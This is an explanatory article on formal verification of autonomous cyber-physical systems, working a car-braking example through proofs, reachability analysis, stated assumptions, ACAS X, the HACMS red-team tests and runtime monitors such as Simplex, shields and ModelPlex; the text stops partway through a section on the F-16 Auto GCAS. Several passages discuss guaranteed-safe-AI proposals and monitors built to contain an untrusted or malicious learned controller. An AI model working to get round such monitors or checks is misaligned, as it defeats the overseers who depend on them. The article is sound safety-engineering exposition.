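# Formal verification of autonomous cyber-physical systems: what it can guarantee, and how its failure models compare with cryptography's adversary models

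## What a formal guarantee about a physical machine says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automatic checking to establish that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It took its present form in computer science in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because testing can expose bugs but cannot show that none remain. Most of industry was slow to adopt it, but chip designers were the exception, largely for financial reasons. Michael, Drusinsky and Wijesekera (2021), who questioned seven verification researchers for *Formal Verification of Cyberphysical Systems*, recall that Intel took a US$475 million charge to replace Pentium processors that had a division error testing could hardly have found.

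A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car, a drone or an insulin pump, in which software senses and controls a physical process. It is autonomous when it chooses actions without a human approving each one. Proofs about autonomous systems have to cover motion as well as code, and they matter more than proofs about supervised machines because nobody stands by to correct a bad decision. Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds that it is often unclear what the right action would have been. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), adds that the surroundings are unpredictable and that some components are black boxes whose inner workings the verifier cannot model directly. Trained neural networks are the usual example.

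### The parts of a proof

Every proof about a cyber-physical system has four parts: a model of the machine, a model of its surroundings, a specification, and a set of assumptions. A car approaching an obstacle illustrates all four.

The model of the machine describes a car travelling at speed $v$. After its software decides to brake, the car keeps its speed for a delay $\tau$ and then slows at a rate of at least $b$. The model of the surroundings is a straight road with a stationary obstacle. The specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must never do, is that the car never reaches the obstacle. The assumptions are the conditions that must hold in reality for the result to apply: the delay is never longer than $\tau$, the brakes and the road together slow the car at a rate of at least $b$, and the sensor reports the distance correctly.

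Take a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), a delay of 0.3 s and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s². The car covers 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m before the brakes act. Braking to a standstill takes another $v^2/2b$ = 225/12 = 18.75 m. So

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 \text{ m}$$

and a car that decides to brake with more than 23.25 m to spare stops short of the obstacle. This result covers more than one test drive. The model permits any braking rate from 6 m/s² upwards and any delay up to 0.3 s, and the conclusion holds for all of them.

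Specifications can be wrong too. A car required never to touch another object would violate its specification if another driver rolled into it at a red light. Knut Åkesson of Chalmers University told Michael and colleagues that, in his work with industrial partners, an apparent violation often turns out to be a mistake in the formal specification rather than the implementation.

### Three methods

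In model checking, a program explores every state that a model can enter and looks for one that violates the specification. The method suits models with finitely many states, such as the decision rules of a robot. Farrell and colleagues describe how researchers used it to check the high-level rules that select the behaviour of Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Klaus Havelund of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory told Michael and colleagues that the main difficulty for model checkers is the number of states in software of realistic size. Even thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion possible combinations.

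Theorem proving derives the result from axioms by logical steps, each of which a computer checks. It can treat infinitely many states at once, because speed and braking rate may stay symbols, as they do in the formula above. Platzer writes a safety theorem in the form

$$\varphi \rightarrow [\alpha]\psi$$

which means that if the system starts in a state where $\varphi$ is true, then $\psi$ is true after every possible run of the model $\alpha$. For the car, $\varphi$ would require enough initial distance and $\psi$ would state that the car has not reached the obstacle. The model $\alpha$ need not fix when the car accelerates. It can permit acceleration whenever some condition $C$ holds and leave braking available at all times, and the attempt to prove the theorem then exposes what $C$ must contain. (Here it has to leave room for the speed that the car gains before its next decision, as well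 as for the stopping distance.) Platzer's prover, KeYmaera X, rests on a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, so there is little in which a hidden error could make a false theorem pass. The price is labour: Havelund's view is that provers take considerable manual effort even on small models.

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which is every state a system can enter from given starting states within a given time, and checks whether that set overlaps the forbidden region. The tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) compares this with simulation. A simulation follows the path from one starting state under one sequence of disturbances. Reachability analysis takes the whole set of starting states, computes every state the system could reach in one short time step under any permitted disturbance, adds those states to the set, and repeats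 until the time is up. This is equivalent to running infinitely many simulations side by side. It can be fast for systems with linear equations. Maler cites an early program that computed 1,000 steps for a system of 200 variables within two minutes. Nonlinear systems were much harder when he wrote. One technique divides the state space into fixed cubes and approximates the motion in each with a linear equation. He judged it impractical beyond three dimensions, though a later variant avoids the grid by building each box around the current set.

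### Why tools over-approximate

The car is a hybrid system because its model mixes discrete steps, such as the decision to brake, with continuous motion. For general hybrid systems, exact reachability is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Reachability is decidable for a finite-state machine with ordinary clocks, but Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) showed in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes it undecidable.

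Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with a finite program and two counters that can grow without limit. The journal version, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), gives the full translation into clocks. A counter with the value $u$ becomes a clock with the reading $2^{1-u}$, so the counts 0, 1 and 2 become the readings 2, 1 and ½. Adding one to the counter halves the reading, and subtracting one doubles it. The stopwatch makes both operations possible. A clock that never reads more than a few seconds can therefore store an unlimited count, because its reading is a real number and can be halved indefinitely. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a hybrid system reaches a given state could also decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts, and no algorithm can do that.

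The same paper identifies a class of systems for which the question is decidable. Each variable must change at a rate within a fixed range, independently of the others, and must be reset whenever that range changes. Few vehicles meet these conditions. A car's position changes at a rate that depends on its speed, and braking changes that speed gradually instead of resetting it.

Mitra concludes in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for the wider class. This is true in the sense that no single procedure can settle every model. Individual models can still be easy to verify, as the stopping distance was. Henzinger and colleagues cite practical examples that the tool HyTech had analysed, even though it was not guaranteed to finish.

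Most tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the model can reach and possibly more. One method in Maler's tutorial draws a simple shape around the states at the start and end of a time step, then pushes its faces outward until the shape must also contain every state in between. If this enlarged set misses the forbidden region, so does the true set inside it. If the two overlap, the overlap may contain only states the model cannot reach. Such a tool can therefore prove a model safe but cannot prove it unsafe, as *Divide and Conquer* (Schupp, Nellen and Ábrahám, 2017) states. Suppose that the obstacle is 24 m away. The model car stops after 23.25 m at most, but a tool whose enlarged set extends to 24.5 m will report a possible collision, which is a false alarm. As long as the enlarged set does contain every reachable state, the tool cannot make the opposite error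 of declaring the model safe when it permits a crash. A method with this property is called sound.

False alarms can be hard to recognise. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) notes that the paths a tool collects may include whole branches that the model could never take. False alarms also come from the way the surroundings are described. If a verifier specifies only that a gust of wind stays below some strength, the analysis has to allow for wind that swings from one extreme to the other at any frequency. Maler warns that allowing such unrealistic wind can make the result too pessimistic. A more realistic wind model shrinks the set of possible paths but adds variables to the computation. Conservatism is the performance lost in guarding against behaviour that the model allows but that rarely or never occurs in reality.

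### A valid proof and a crash

Soundness concerns the model, so the guarantee can fail on a road that differs from it. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the same car still covers 4.5 m during the delay, but braking takes 225/8 = 28.1 m, for a total of about 32.6 m. If its software brakes at just over 23.25 m, as the proof permits, the car hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

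The proof was correct. It established that a car which brakes at 6 m/s² or more stops in time, and the crash does not disprove that. The assumption that the car would always brake that hard was false, and a tool that examines only the model cannot detect this. The designer could redo the proof with 4 m/s², but then on every dry road the car would have to keep about 9.4 m more distance than it needs, and on ice it could not brake at even 4 m/s².

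Unwritten assumptions about the physical environment caused several recalls of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design* by Fu, Guo and colleagues. Farrell and colleagues report a milder case from a project on removing debris from orbit. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps a drifting object, and verified the design both by static proof and by monitoring it while it ran. The requirements seemed satisfied in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed then revealed hardware limits that the simulation had not shown.

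### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from proof to reality as a rule:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $x$ is the material used to design it, such as training data or calibration logs, and $\hat{G}$ is the property proved of them. $w$ is the real system, $e$ is its operating environment, and $G$ is the corresponding claim about what the real system does. $A$ stands for the assumptions, and $u$ is the pairing of the real things with their models. If the property is proved of the model and the assumptions are true, then the corresponding claim about the real system is also true.

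The proof supplies only the first of the two conditions. Evidence for $A$ must come from measurement, testing or monitoring, so the three researchers require assumptions to be falsifiable, which rules out "the environment behaves reasonably". They also call an assumption a necessary condition for the guarantee, which is a little too strong. With 40 m of clear road, the car on the wet surface would have stopped safely even though its braking assumption was false. When $A$ is false, the rule does not establish whether the system is safe, and any remaining safety comes from luck or spare margin.

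To find out how well researchers state these assumptions, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking systems while they operate. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, tried to put each assumption into formal notation, and labelled it by subject. An assumption could have several labels, so the shares below are of 637 labels rather than 423 assumptions. The car examples are added for illustration.

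| Category | Share of labels | What it would cover for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations of motion describe the car well enough |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The obstacle stands still |
| Physical | 18.7% | The delay is at most 0.3 s and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The measured distance is correct |

Faults and tampering belong to the external constraints. Within that category, fixed resources such as simulators and cost maps account for 10.0% of all labels, the environment and other agents for 7.1%, and faults, tampering and human behaviour together for the remaining 1.9%. Among the guarantees, safety is the most frequent label at 27%, and security accounts for 1%.

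The small share for sensing and perception matters more, because perception errors are a known cause of unsafe behaviour. Yet perception assumptions supported safety guarantees less often than they supported guarantees about feasibility or performance. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout. One paper in the survey does better by proving safety on the condition that at most $k$ measurements go missing in any window of $m$, which an engineer can check against a log. Six years before the survey, Platzer had argued that logic can reduce the controller's safety-relevant error to zero, but only if sensor errors stay within bounds, and he called justifying those bounds the true challenge.

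The figures for faults and security deserve less weight. Li and colleagues excluded papers on cyber-physical security, real-time scheduling and human interaction, so they were likely to count few attacks. They acknowledge that the label for system abstraction, which alone accounts for 35.5%, is broad enough to have absorbed assumptions that belonged under sensing or neural networks. Papers also omit things for lack of space. The survey is evidence of what researchers write down, and engineers who build the machines may check much more.

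Two kinds of model could help make such assumptions precise. A failure model describes how components may go wrong and how many may do so at once. For the car, it might allow either of two brake circuits to lose pressure, but never both on the same trip. An adversary model, used in cryptography, describes what an attacker can see, do and compute, and what counts as a successful attack. For an encrypted message, the attacker might be able to read all traffic and use any feasible amount of computation, and the attack would succeed if it revealed anything about the content beyond its length.

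A failure model, like an adversary model, has to be broad enough to be true and simple enough to reason with. Views of formal verification differ mainly on whether anyone can write such a model for an autonomous machine. The most ambitious view is that engineers should prove the whole system safe, including the components that learned their behaviour from data. A more modest view limits proof to a runtime monitor, a small component that checks the system as it operates and can block its actions or hand over to a simple fallback controller. Sceptics expect the model's assumptions to fail too often for engineers to rely mainly on proof in either form, and would give more weight to other evidence, such as testing and operating experience.

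## The case for proving the whole system safe

Two groups of researchers want to prove whole systems safe. Platzer and other specialists in cyber-physical systems apply this approach to cars, aircraft and robots. The second group worries about AI systems that may become more intelligent than their designers, and wants to extend the same methods to those systems.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most far-reaching proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They would therefore require every powerful program to carry a machine-checkable proof that running it satisfies a specification. Processors, drones and DNA synthesisers would be built not to operate without such a proof. Finding one can be extremely hard, but checking it is easy. A complete checker for Metamath, a library of formal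 mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. People could let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, provided they understood the specification and trusted the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable attacker may find it. This holds if the axioms describe the machine exactly. If the axioms allow behavior that the machine can't produce, the violation may exist only in the description, like the false alarms that over-approximation produces. And if the axioms leave something out, an attacker may break a machine that has a valid proof of safety.

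In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a broader family of methods with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof that no violation can occur or a bound on the probability of one.

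They grade each component because the family covers a wide range of approaches. An opaque simulator trained on data is a level 1 world model. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are level 3, and models formally proved to be sound simplifications of physical law are level 4. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. The lowest of these, level 8, is a search that can report how much it has left uncovered.

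Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing can replace such a proof. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. A proof whose world model already allows for aggressive driving would hold however common it became.

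### Designing for proof

The safety of hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every system. Supporters of whole-system verification argue that this need not prevent them from proving a system safe, because engineers never have to verify an arbitrary design. They can choose one that has a proof and reject those that do not.

Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn how to do a task, and AI tools would then rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code with a proof. They expect no loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks lies in learning and ends once training is complete. This is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that a system able to turn all its own knowledge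 into code may have to be as intelligent as a human, in which case the technique could arrive too late. They are more hopeful about using a second AI to study the first one's network from outside.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not require replacing the network. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, modelling the world may be easier than understanding the system that acts in it. A verifier can then check the system's outputs against the world model without anyone having to understand how the network works.

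Experience with ordinary software supports designing for proof. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, compared eight verified programs and advise against verifying existing code. Verifiers of old code have to work out what it was meant to do, whereas developers who know they will need a proof can make choices that make the proof simpler. The effort also depends heavily on the kind of program. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof. The operating-system kernel seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of C, but its proof has about 480,000 lines and took eleven person-years, on top of two for design and coding. Fisher and colleagues speculate that a compiler is easier to verify because it works in separate passes, each with its own proof, and because a correct compiler is easier to define than a correct kernel.

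### The stopping car, proved

To make a safety proof feasible, Platzer leaves the details of the learned component out of the model and lists only the actions the component might choose. He writes such models in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix computer instructions with differential equations. The prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic, and researchers have confirmed that the logic is sound using two other provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

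The car shows how such a proof works. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle and $v$ the speed. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the controller chooses either to accelerate at a rate $A$ or to brake at a rate $b$. Filling in Platzer's general pattern gives this model:

$$\big(((?C;\ a:=A)\ \cup\ a:=-b);\ t:=0;\ \{d'=-v,\ v'=a,\ t'=1\ \&\ v\ge 0 \wedge t\le\varepsilon\}\big)^{*}$$

The sign $\cup$ means a free choice between two actions, and the test $?C$ blocks acceleration unless condition $C$ is true. The braces describe the motion, in which distance shrinks at the rate $v$ and speed changes at the rate $a$, for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds and only while the speed is not negative. The star repeats the whole sequence any number of times. Braking takes effect as soon as the controller chooses it, so the cycle time $\varepsilon$ replaces the earlier delay $\tau$.

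A proof about endless repetition needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true through every cycle. Here it is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

which means that the car always has at least its braking distance left. If this holds, $d$ can never be negative, and $d$ can be zero only when $v$ is zero. The worst outcome is that the car comes to rest just touching the obstacle.

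Suppose the invariant is true at the start of a cycle and the controller brakes. The remaining distance shrinks at the rate $v$, and the braking distance $v^2/2b$ shrinks at the rate $v \cdot b/b = v$. The gap between them stays the same, so the invariant still holds. If the brakes are stronger than $b$, the braking distance shrinks faster and the gap grows.

Acceleration needs more care. During a full cycle the car covers $\varepsilon v$ at its present speed plus $A\varepsilon^2/2$ from speeding up, and it ends at the speed $v + A\varepsilon$. For the invariant to be true at that point, the car needs

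$$d - \left(\varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}\right) \ge \frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}$$

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms turns this into the condition $C$:

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon v\right)$$

The first term is the braking distance from the present speed. The last bracket is the distance the car travels during the cycle. The factor in front of it is $A/b + 1$ because the car uses up that distance and each metre travelled while accelerating adds $A/b$ metres to the later braking distance. A prover that started without $C$ would be unable to get past this inequality.

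With $v$ = 15 m/s, $b$ = 6 m/s², $A$ = 2 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 s, the braking distance is 18.75 m and the car covers 0.09 + 4.5 = 4.59 m in one cycle. Multiplying 4.59 m by the factor of 4/3 gives 6.12 m, so the car may accelerate only if it has at least 18.75 + 6.12 = 24.87 m. If it starts with exactly that distance, it ends the cycle at 15.6 m/s with 20.28 m left, which equals its braking distance at that speed. Setting $A$ to zero gives the earlier figure of 23.25 m.

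The condition becomes stricter as $A$ or $\varepsilon$ increases, so a shorter cycle or gentler acceleration is safe too. Both of the controller's choices preserve the invariant, so any sequence of them does too. The theorem therefore covers every controller that respects $C$, whether programmed by an engineer or learned by a neural network. It also covers a controller that never moves the car, so it doesn't show that the car can reach its destination. To prove that, Platzer uses a second operator, $\langle\alpha\rangle$, for claims that at least one run of the model ends in a desired state.

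### Advice to pilots

Researchers have applied the same pattern to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to tell pilots when to climb or descend. Its advice comes from a precomputed table that Platzer describes as dividing the possible situations into half a trillion regions. He considers a proof that includes the whole table infeasible. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, Platzer among them, instead worked out the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe, and proved that aircraft which stay within them do not collide. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of their first theorem, here with the safe region written as $L$:

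$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow [((\mathit{advisory};\ ?L\ \cup\ \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion})^*]\ \mathit{nocol}$$

$L$ does the job that $C$ did for the car. In each round the system either issues new advice that passes the test $L$ or leaves the old advice in place. The pilot then accelerates up or down, both aircraft move, and the theorem establishes $\mathit{nocol}$, which means that they do not collide. A situation lies in $L$ if the pilot can follow the advice without ever needing new advice. Jeannin and colleagues first defined $L$ as a condition on every future moment, then derived an explicit formula that a computer can evaluate for particular positions and speeds. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human effort.

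The team then compared the safe regions with the advice in a version of the real system and found conflicts. A conflict does not necessarily lead to a collision, because $L$ requires advice to be safe without later correction, while the real system can correct its advice. But each conflict gives the designers a specific situation to examine. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a clearer failure in a neural network for the same task. After telling a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network unsafely reversed the instruction and ordered a descent at that rate.

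The proof covers two aircraft approaching each other in a vertical plane, each with a safety zone shaped like a hockey puck, and assumes that pilots react within a set time. It leaves out any third aircraft, errors in the measured positions, and the software that looks up the advice. The other aircraft's behaviour is a further difficulty, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the encounter as a game in which the designer does not choose that aircraft's moves.

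### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against deliberate attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme assumed that attackers knew the whole design and all the source code but could not touch the vehicle, and that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA hired a red team of professional penetration testers and first gave them six weeks with the original vehicles. The team took over a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer. They also compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or flown it elsewhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

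The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved three properties. The software is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks. It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. Every valid message that reaches the vehicle eventually gets a response from the motor controller. The red team again had six weeks and the complete source code, but this time could not break in.

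Real vehicles also contain unverified software, so the next version deliberately included some. A Linux system with camera software shared the mission computer with verified code, and seL4 kept the two apart. The kernel's proofs establish that its C code behaves only as its specification allows, and that no component can alter another's data or gain new access unless a fixed policy permits it. The red team received administrator rights inside the Linux section and could run any program there. After six weeks, Fisher and colleagues report, it had neither escaped from that section nor disrupted the operation of either aircraft. When it attacked from on board the quadcopter in flight, it destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flying kept working.

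In February 2017 the Little Bird flew an autonomous mission near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never touched the controls. The programme also fitted seL4-based software to a ground robot and a heavy military transporter, according to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4.

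One team's failure in six weeks does not prove that every attacker would fail. The result is still informative because the red team had broken into the same kinds of vehicle before the rebuild, and because attacking real machines tested the assumptions behind the proofs as well as the code. The test did not cover radio jamming or physical tampering.

The kernel's proofs do not exclude timing channels, which can leak a secret to a component through the time an operation takes. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) also lists the kernel's start-up code as unverified, and the memory-management hardware and caches as modelled only abstractly. No theorem covered the whole aircraft, and the argument from the kernel's proofs to the security of the complete system was informal. Compromised camera software could still send false data, so the mission software had to check it.

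The programme also proved nothing about whether the helicopter would avoid terrain. The seL4 theorems cover only code, and the ACAS X theorem only motion. Platzer describes a tool chain, VeriPhy, that extends a theorem about motion to the machine code that runs on the vehicle, but he reported in 2019 that its demonstrations were small-scale.

### The objection that no world model is complete

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, doubt that anyone can prove how an autonomous machine's actions will affect its surroundings because, they argue, no model of the real world is ever precise. They therefore verify only the machine's decisions, proving that it never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. This guarantee holds even if the model of the world is inaccurate, but the machine can still crash if it mistakenly believes an unsafe option is safe.

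Dalrymple and colleagues want to keep the guarantee about effects. They reply that a world model need not be complete or exact if it over-approximates everything relevant to the specification. The stopping proof did this by allowing any braking rate of 6 m/s² or more. They propose to treat people the same way. The model would list actions a person might take, without predicting which, and the verifier would have to prove safety for all of them.

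The reply removes the need for prediction, but it assumes that nothing relevant lies outside the model, which no proof can establish. The C compiler CompCert shows how this assumption can fail. Testers who compared C compilers found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, they had found none of the errors in its verified middle section that they found in that section of every other compiler they tested. Even a perfect theory of physics would not make the model complete for larger systems. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which have to come from observation.

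It also commits them to restricting the car enough to keep it safe under every possibility they include. If the world model allows for ice on which the car brakes at only 1 m/s², the distance required before it may accelerate rises from 24.9 m to about 126 m. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out anywhere at any moment, the car may have to stay parked to satisfy the specification.

They further argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a planner needs to predict the course of events it intends to bring about, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course of events that might occur. They also point out that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least states those beliefs where others can challenge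 them. This is an advantage over leaving them unstated, though the beliefs may still be false.

Dalrymple and colleagues would include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $p$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. A car that decides every 0.3 s makes 12,000 decisions an hour. With $p$ at one in a million, the bound for an hour is about 98.8%, which leaves up to a 1.2% chance that the model is wrong at some step and the proof no longer applies. Somebody also has to justify the value of $p$ separately, because the proof doesn't establish it. They therefore want the finished system to monitor for signs that its world model is wrong and hand control to a trustworthy backup if it detects any.

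## The case for proving only a small safety monitor

Platzer's theorem about the stopping car covers every controller that accelerates only when condition $C$ holds, but it doesn't ensure that a neural network meets this requirement. A runtime monitor can enforce it by checking the network's actions and switching to a fallback controller when an action fails the check. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch between controllers, and can treat the network as a black box.

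In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour proving only a small safety monitor because they think nobody currently understands learned components well enough to vouch for them directly. They call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

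Sorting a list shows the idea. A fast but untrusted program sorts the list, and a checker tests whether the output contains the same items in the right order. If not, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the untrusted program does. This works because a wrong list harms nobody until someone uses it. A car cannot undo a collision, so its monitor has to predict one in time to prevent it.

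Call a state recoverable if the fallback controller, taking over at that moment, would keep the system safe from then on. For the car, whose fallback is to brake at the rate $b$, a state is recoverable when $d \ge v^2/2b$. Each control cycle then has four steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor computes every state that the system could enter during the next cycle if it took that action, under every disturbance the model allows.
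3. If all of those states are recoverable, the action goes ahead.
4. If any of them is not, the fallback controller acts instead.

The car from the previous section is travelling at 15 m/s, with a cycle of 0.3 s and brakes that deliver 6 m/s². Its network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the obstacle is 25 m away, the monitor allows the command, because the car needs 24.87 m to accelerate for one cycle and then stop. At 24.5 m, the monitor blocks the command and the car brakes.

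The safety argument is an induction over cycles. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, and suppose that the system is in $R$ when a cycle begins. If the monitor accepts the proposal, every state that the system can enter during the cycle lies in $R$, including the last one. If the monitor rejects it, the fallback acts from a state in $R$, and by the definition of $R$ it keeps the system safe and recoverable. Either way, the next cycle also begins in $R$. So a system that starts in $R$ never leaves it, and since $R$ contains no unsafe states, no violation occurs. ($R$ is an invariant, like the one in Platzer's proof.)

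This argument assumes nothing about the network, so it holds even if the network is faulty or malicious. It does require that the measured state is correct, the model covers the real motion, the monitor finishes its computation in time, and the fallback works when needed.

Sha also had an economic reason for preferring a simple core to several complex programs that vote. Foo's lecture slides on Sha's paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise the finding that dividing a development budget between diverse versions can make a system either more or less reliable. In Sha's model, a program's failure rate is inversely proportional to the effort spent on it. Suppose a single program built with the whole budget completes a mission without failing 90% of the time. If three teams each write a version with a third of the budget, each version's failure rate triples and its reliability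 falls to 73%. A majority vote among them is right only 82% of the time, even if they fail independently. If the single program had been 99% reliable, the vote would have raised that to 99.7%. A simple core avoids this risk because a small budget is enough to make a simple program very reliable.

### Shields, barrier functions and ModelPlex

Simplex takes control away from the untrusted controller altogether, whereas a shield leaves it in charge but rejects or changes individual actions that would take the system out of the safe region. Researchers have used shields in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, to stop it from trying actions that violate a safety rule. At 24.5 m, a shield could refuse the request to accelerate but let the car keep its speed, which needs only 23.25 m.

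Control barrier functions make this correction as small as possible. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out, describes the method for systems of the form $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command, $f$ describes how the system moves without a command, and $g$ describes the command's effect. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A command is acceptable if

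$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) + \nabla h(x)\cdot g(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there, so the inequality limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. The margin may shrink quickly far from the boundary but not at all at the boundary, where $h = 0$, so a system that starts safe stays safe. The function $h$ qualifies as a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one available command that satisfies the inequality. This condition ensures that a safe command is always available, as the fallback does in Simplex. A filter then solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the acceptable command closest to the one the AI requested.

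For the car, $h = d - v^2/2b$ is the distance to spare beyond the braking distance. It changes at the rate $-v(1 + a/b)$, where $a$ is the acceleration. Full braking makes this rate zero, so an acceptable command always exists. With the common choice $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the inequality becomes

$$v\left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right) \le \gamma h$$

At 15 m/s and 24.5 m, $h$ is 5.75 m. If $\gamma$ is 3.5 per second, the filter lets the requested acceleration of 2 m/s² through unchanged. If $\gamma$ is 3, it reduces the acceleration to 0.9 m/s². If $\gamma$ is 1, it makes the car brake at 3.7 m/s², although the danger is still some way off.

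That last setting shows a mismatch between the guarantee, which assumes that the filter observes and corrects the system continuously, and the computer, which does so at intervals. If the computer holds the command for 0.3 s, the car has 0.37 m less than it needs to brake. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges the same mismatch in laboratories, where robots carry out instructions one at a time, and adds a protocol that simulates and checks each instruction before a robot executes it.

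Stefan Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method also checks whether the model still fits reality. It starts from a model already proved safe. The prover derives an arithmetic condition for when at least one run of that model leads from the last measured state to the present one, and proves the condition correct. A computer can evaluate this condition in each cycle. If no run connects the two states, the real system has left the model and the safety theorem no longer applies to it.

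On the wet road, where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car slows from 15 to 13.8 m/s in its first 0.3 s of braking. The model requires 13.2 m/s, so the monitor can raise an alarm within one cycle. But if the car began braking with 24.87 m left, it has 20.55 m left at that point and needs 23.8 m to stop, so the alarm is correct but too late. The monitor could not have raised it earlier, because it can observe the car's grip under hard braking only when the car brakes hard.

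### Evidence from the F-16

The US Air Force has operated a monitor of this general kind since 2014, with the pilot in the role of Simplex's untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents pilots from flying undamaged F-16 fighters into the ground. Such crashes have caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the software rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

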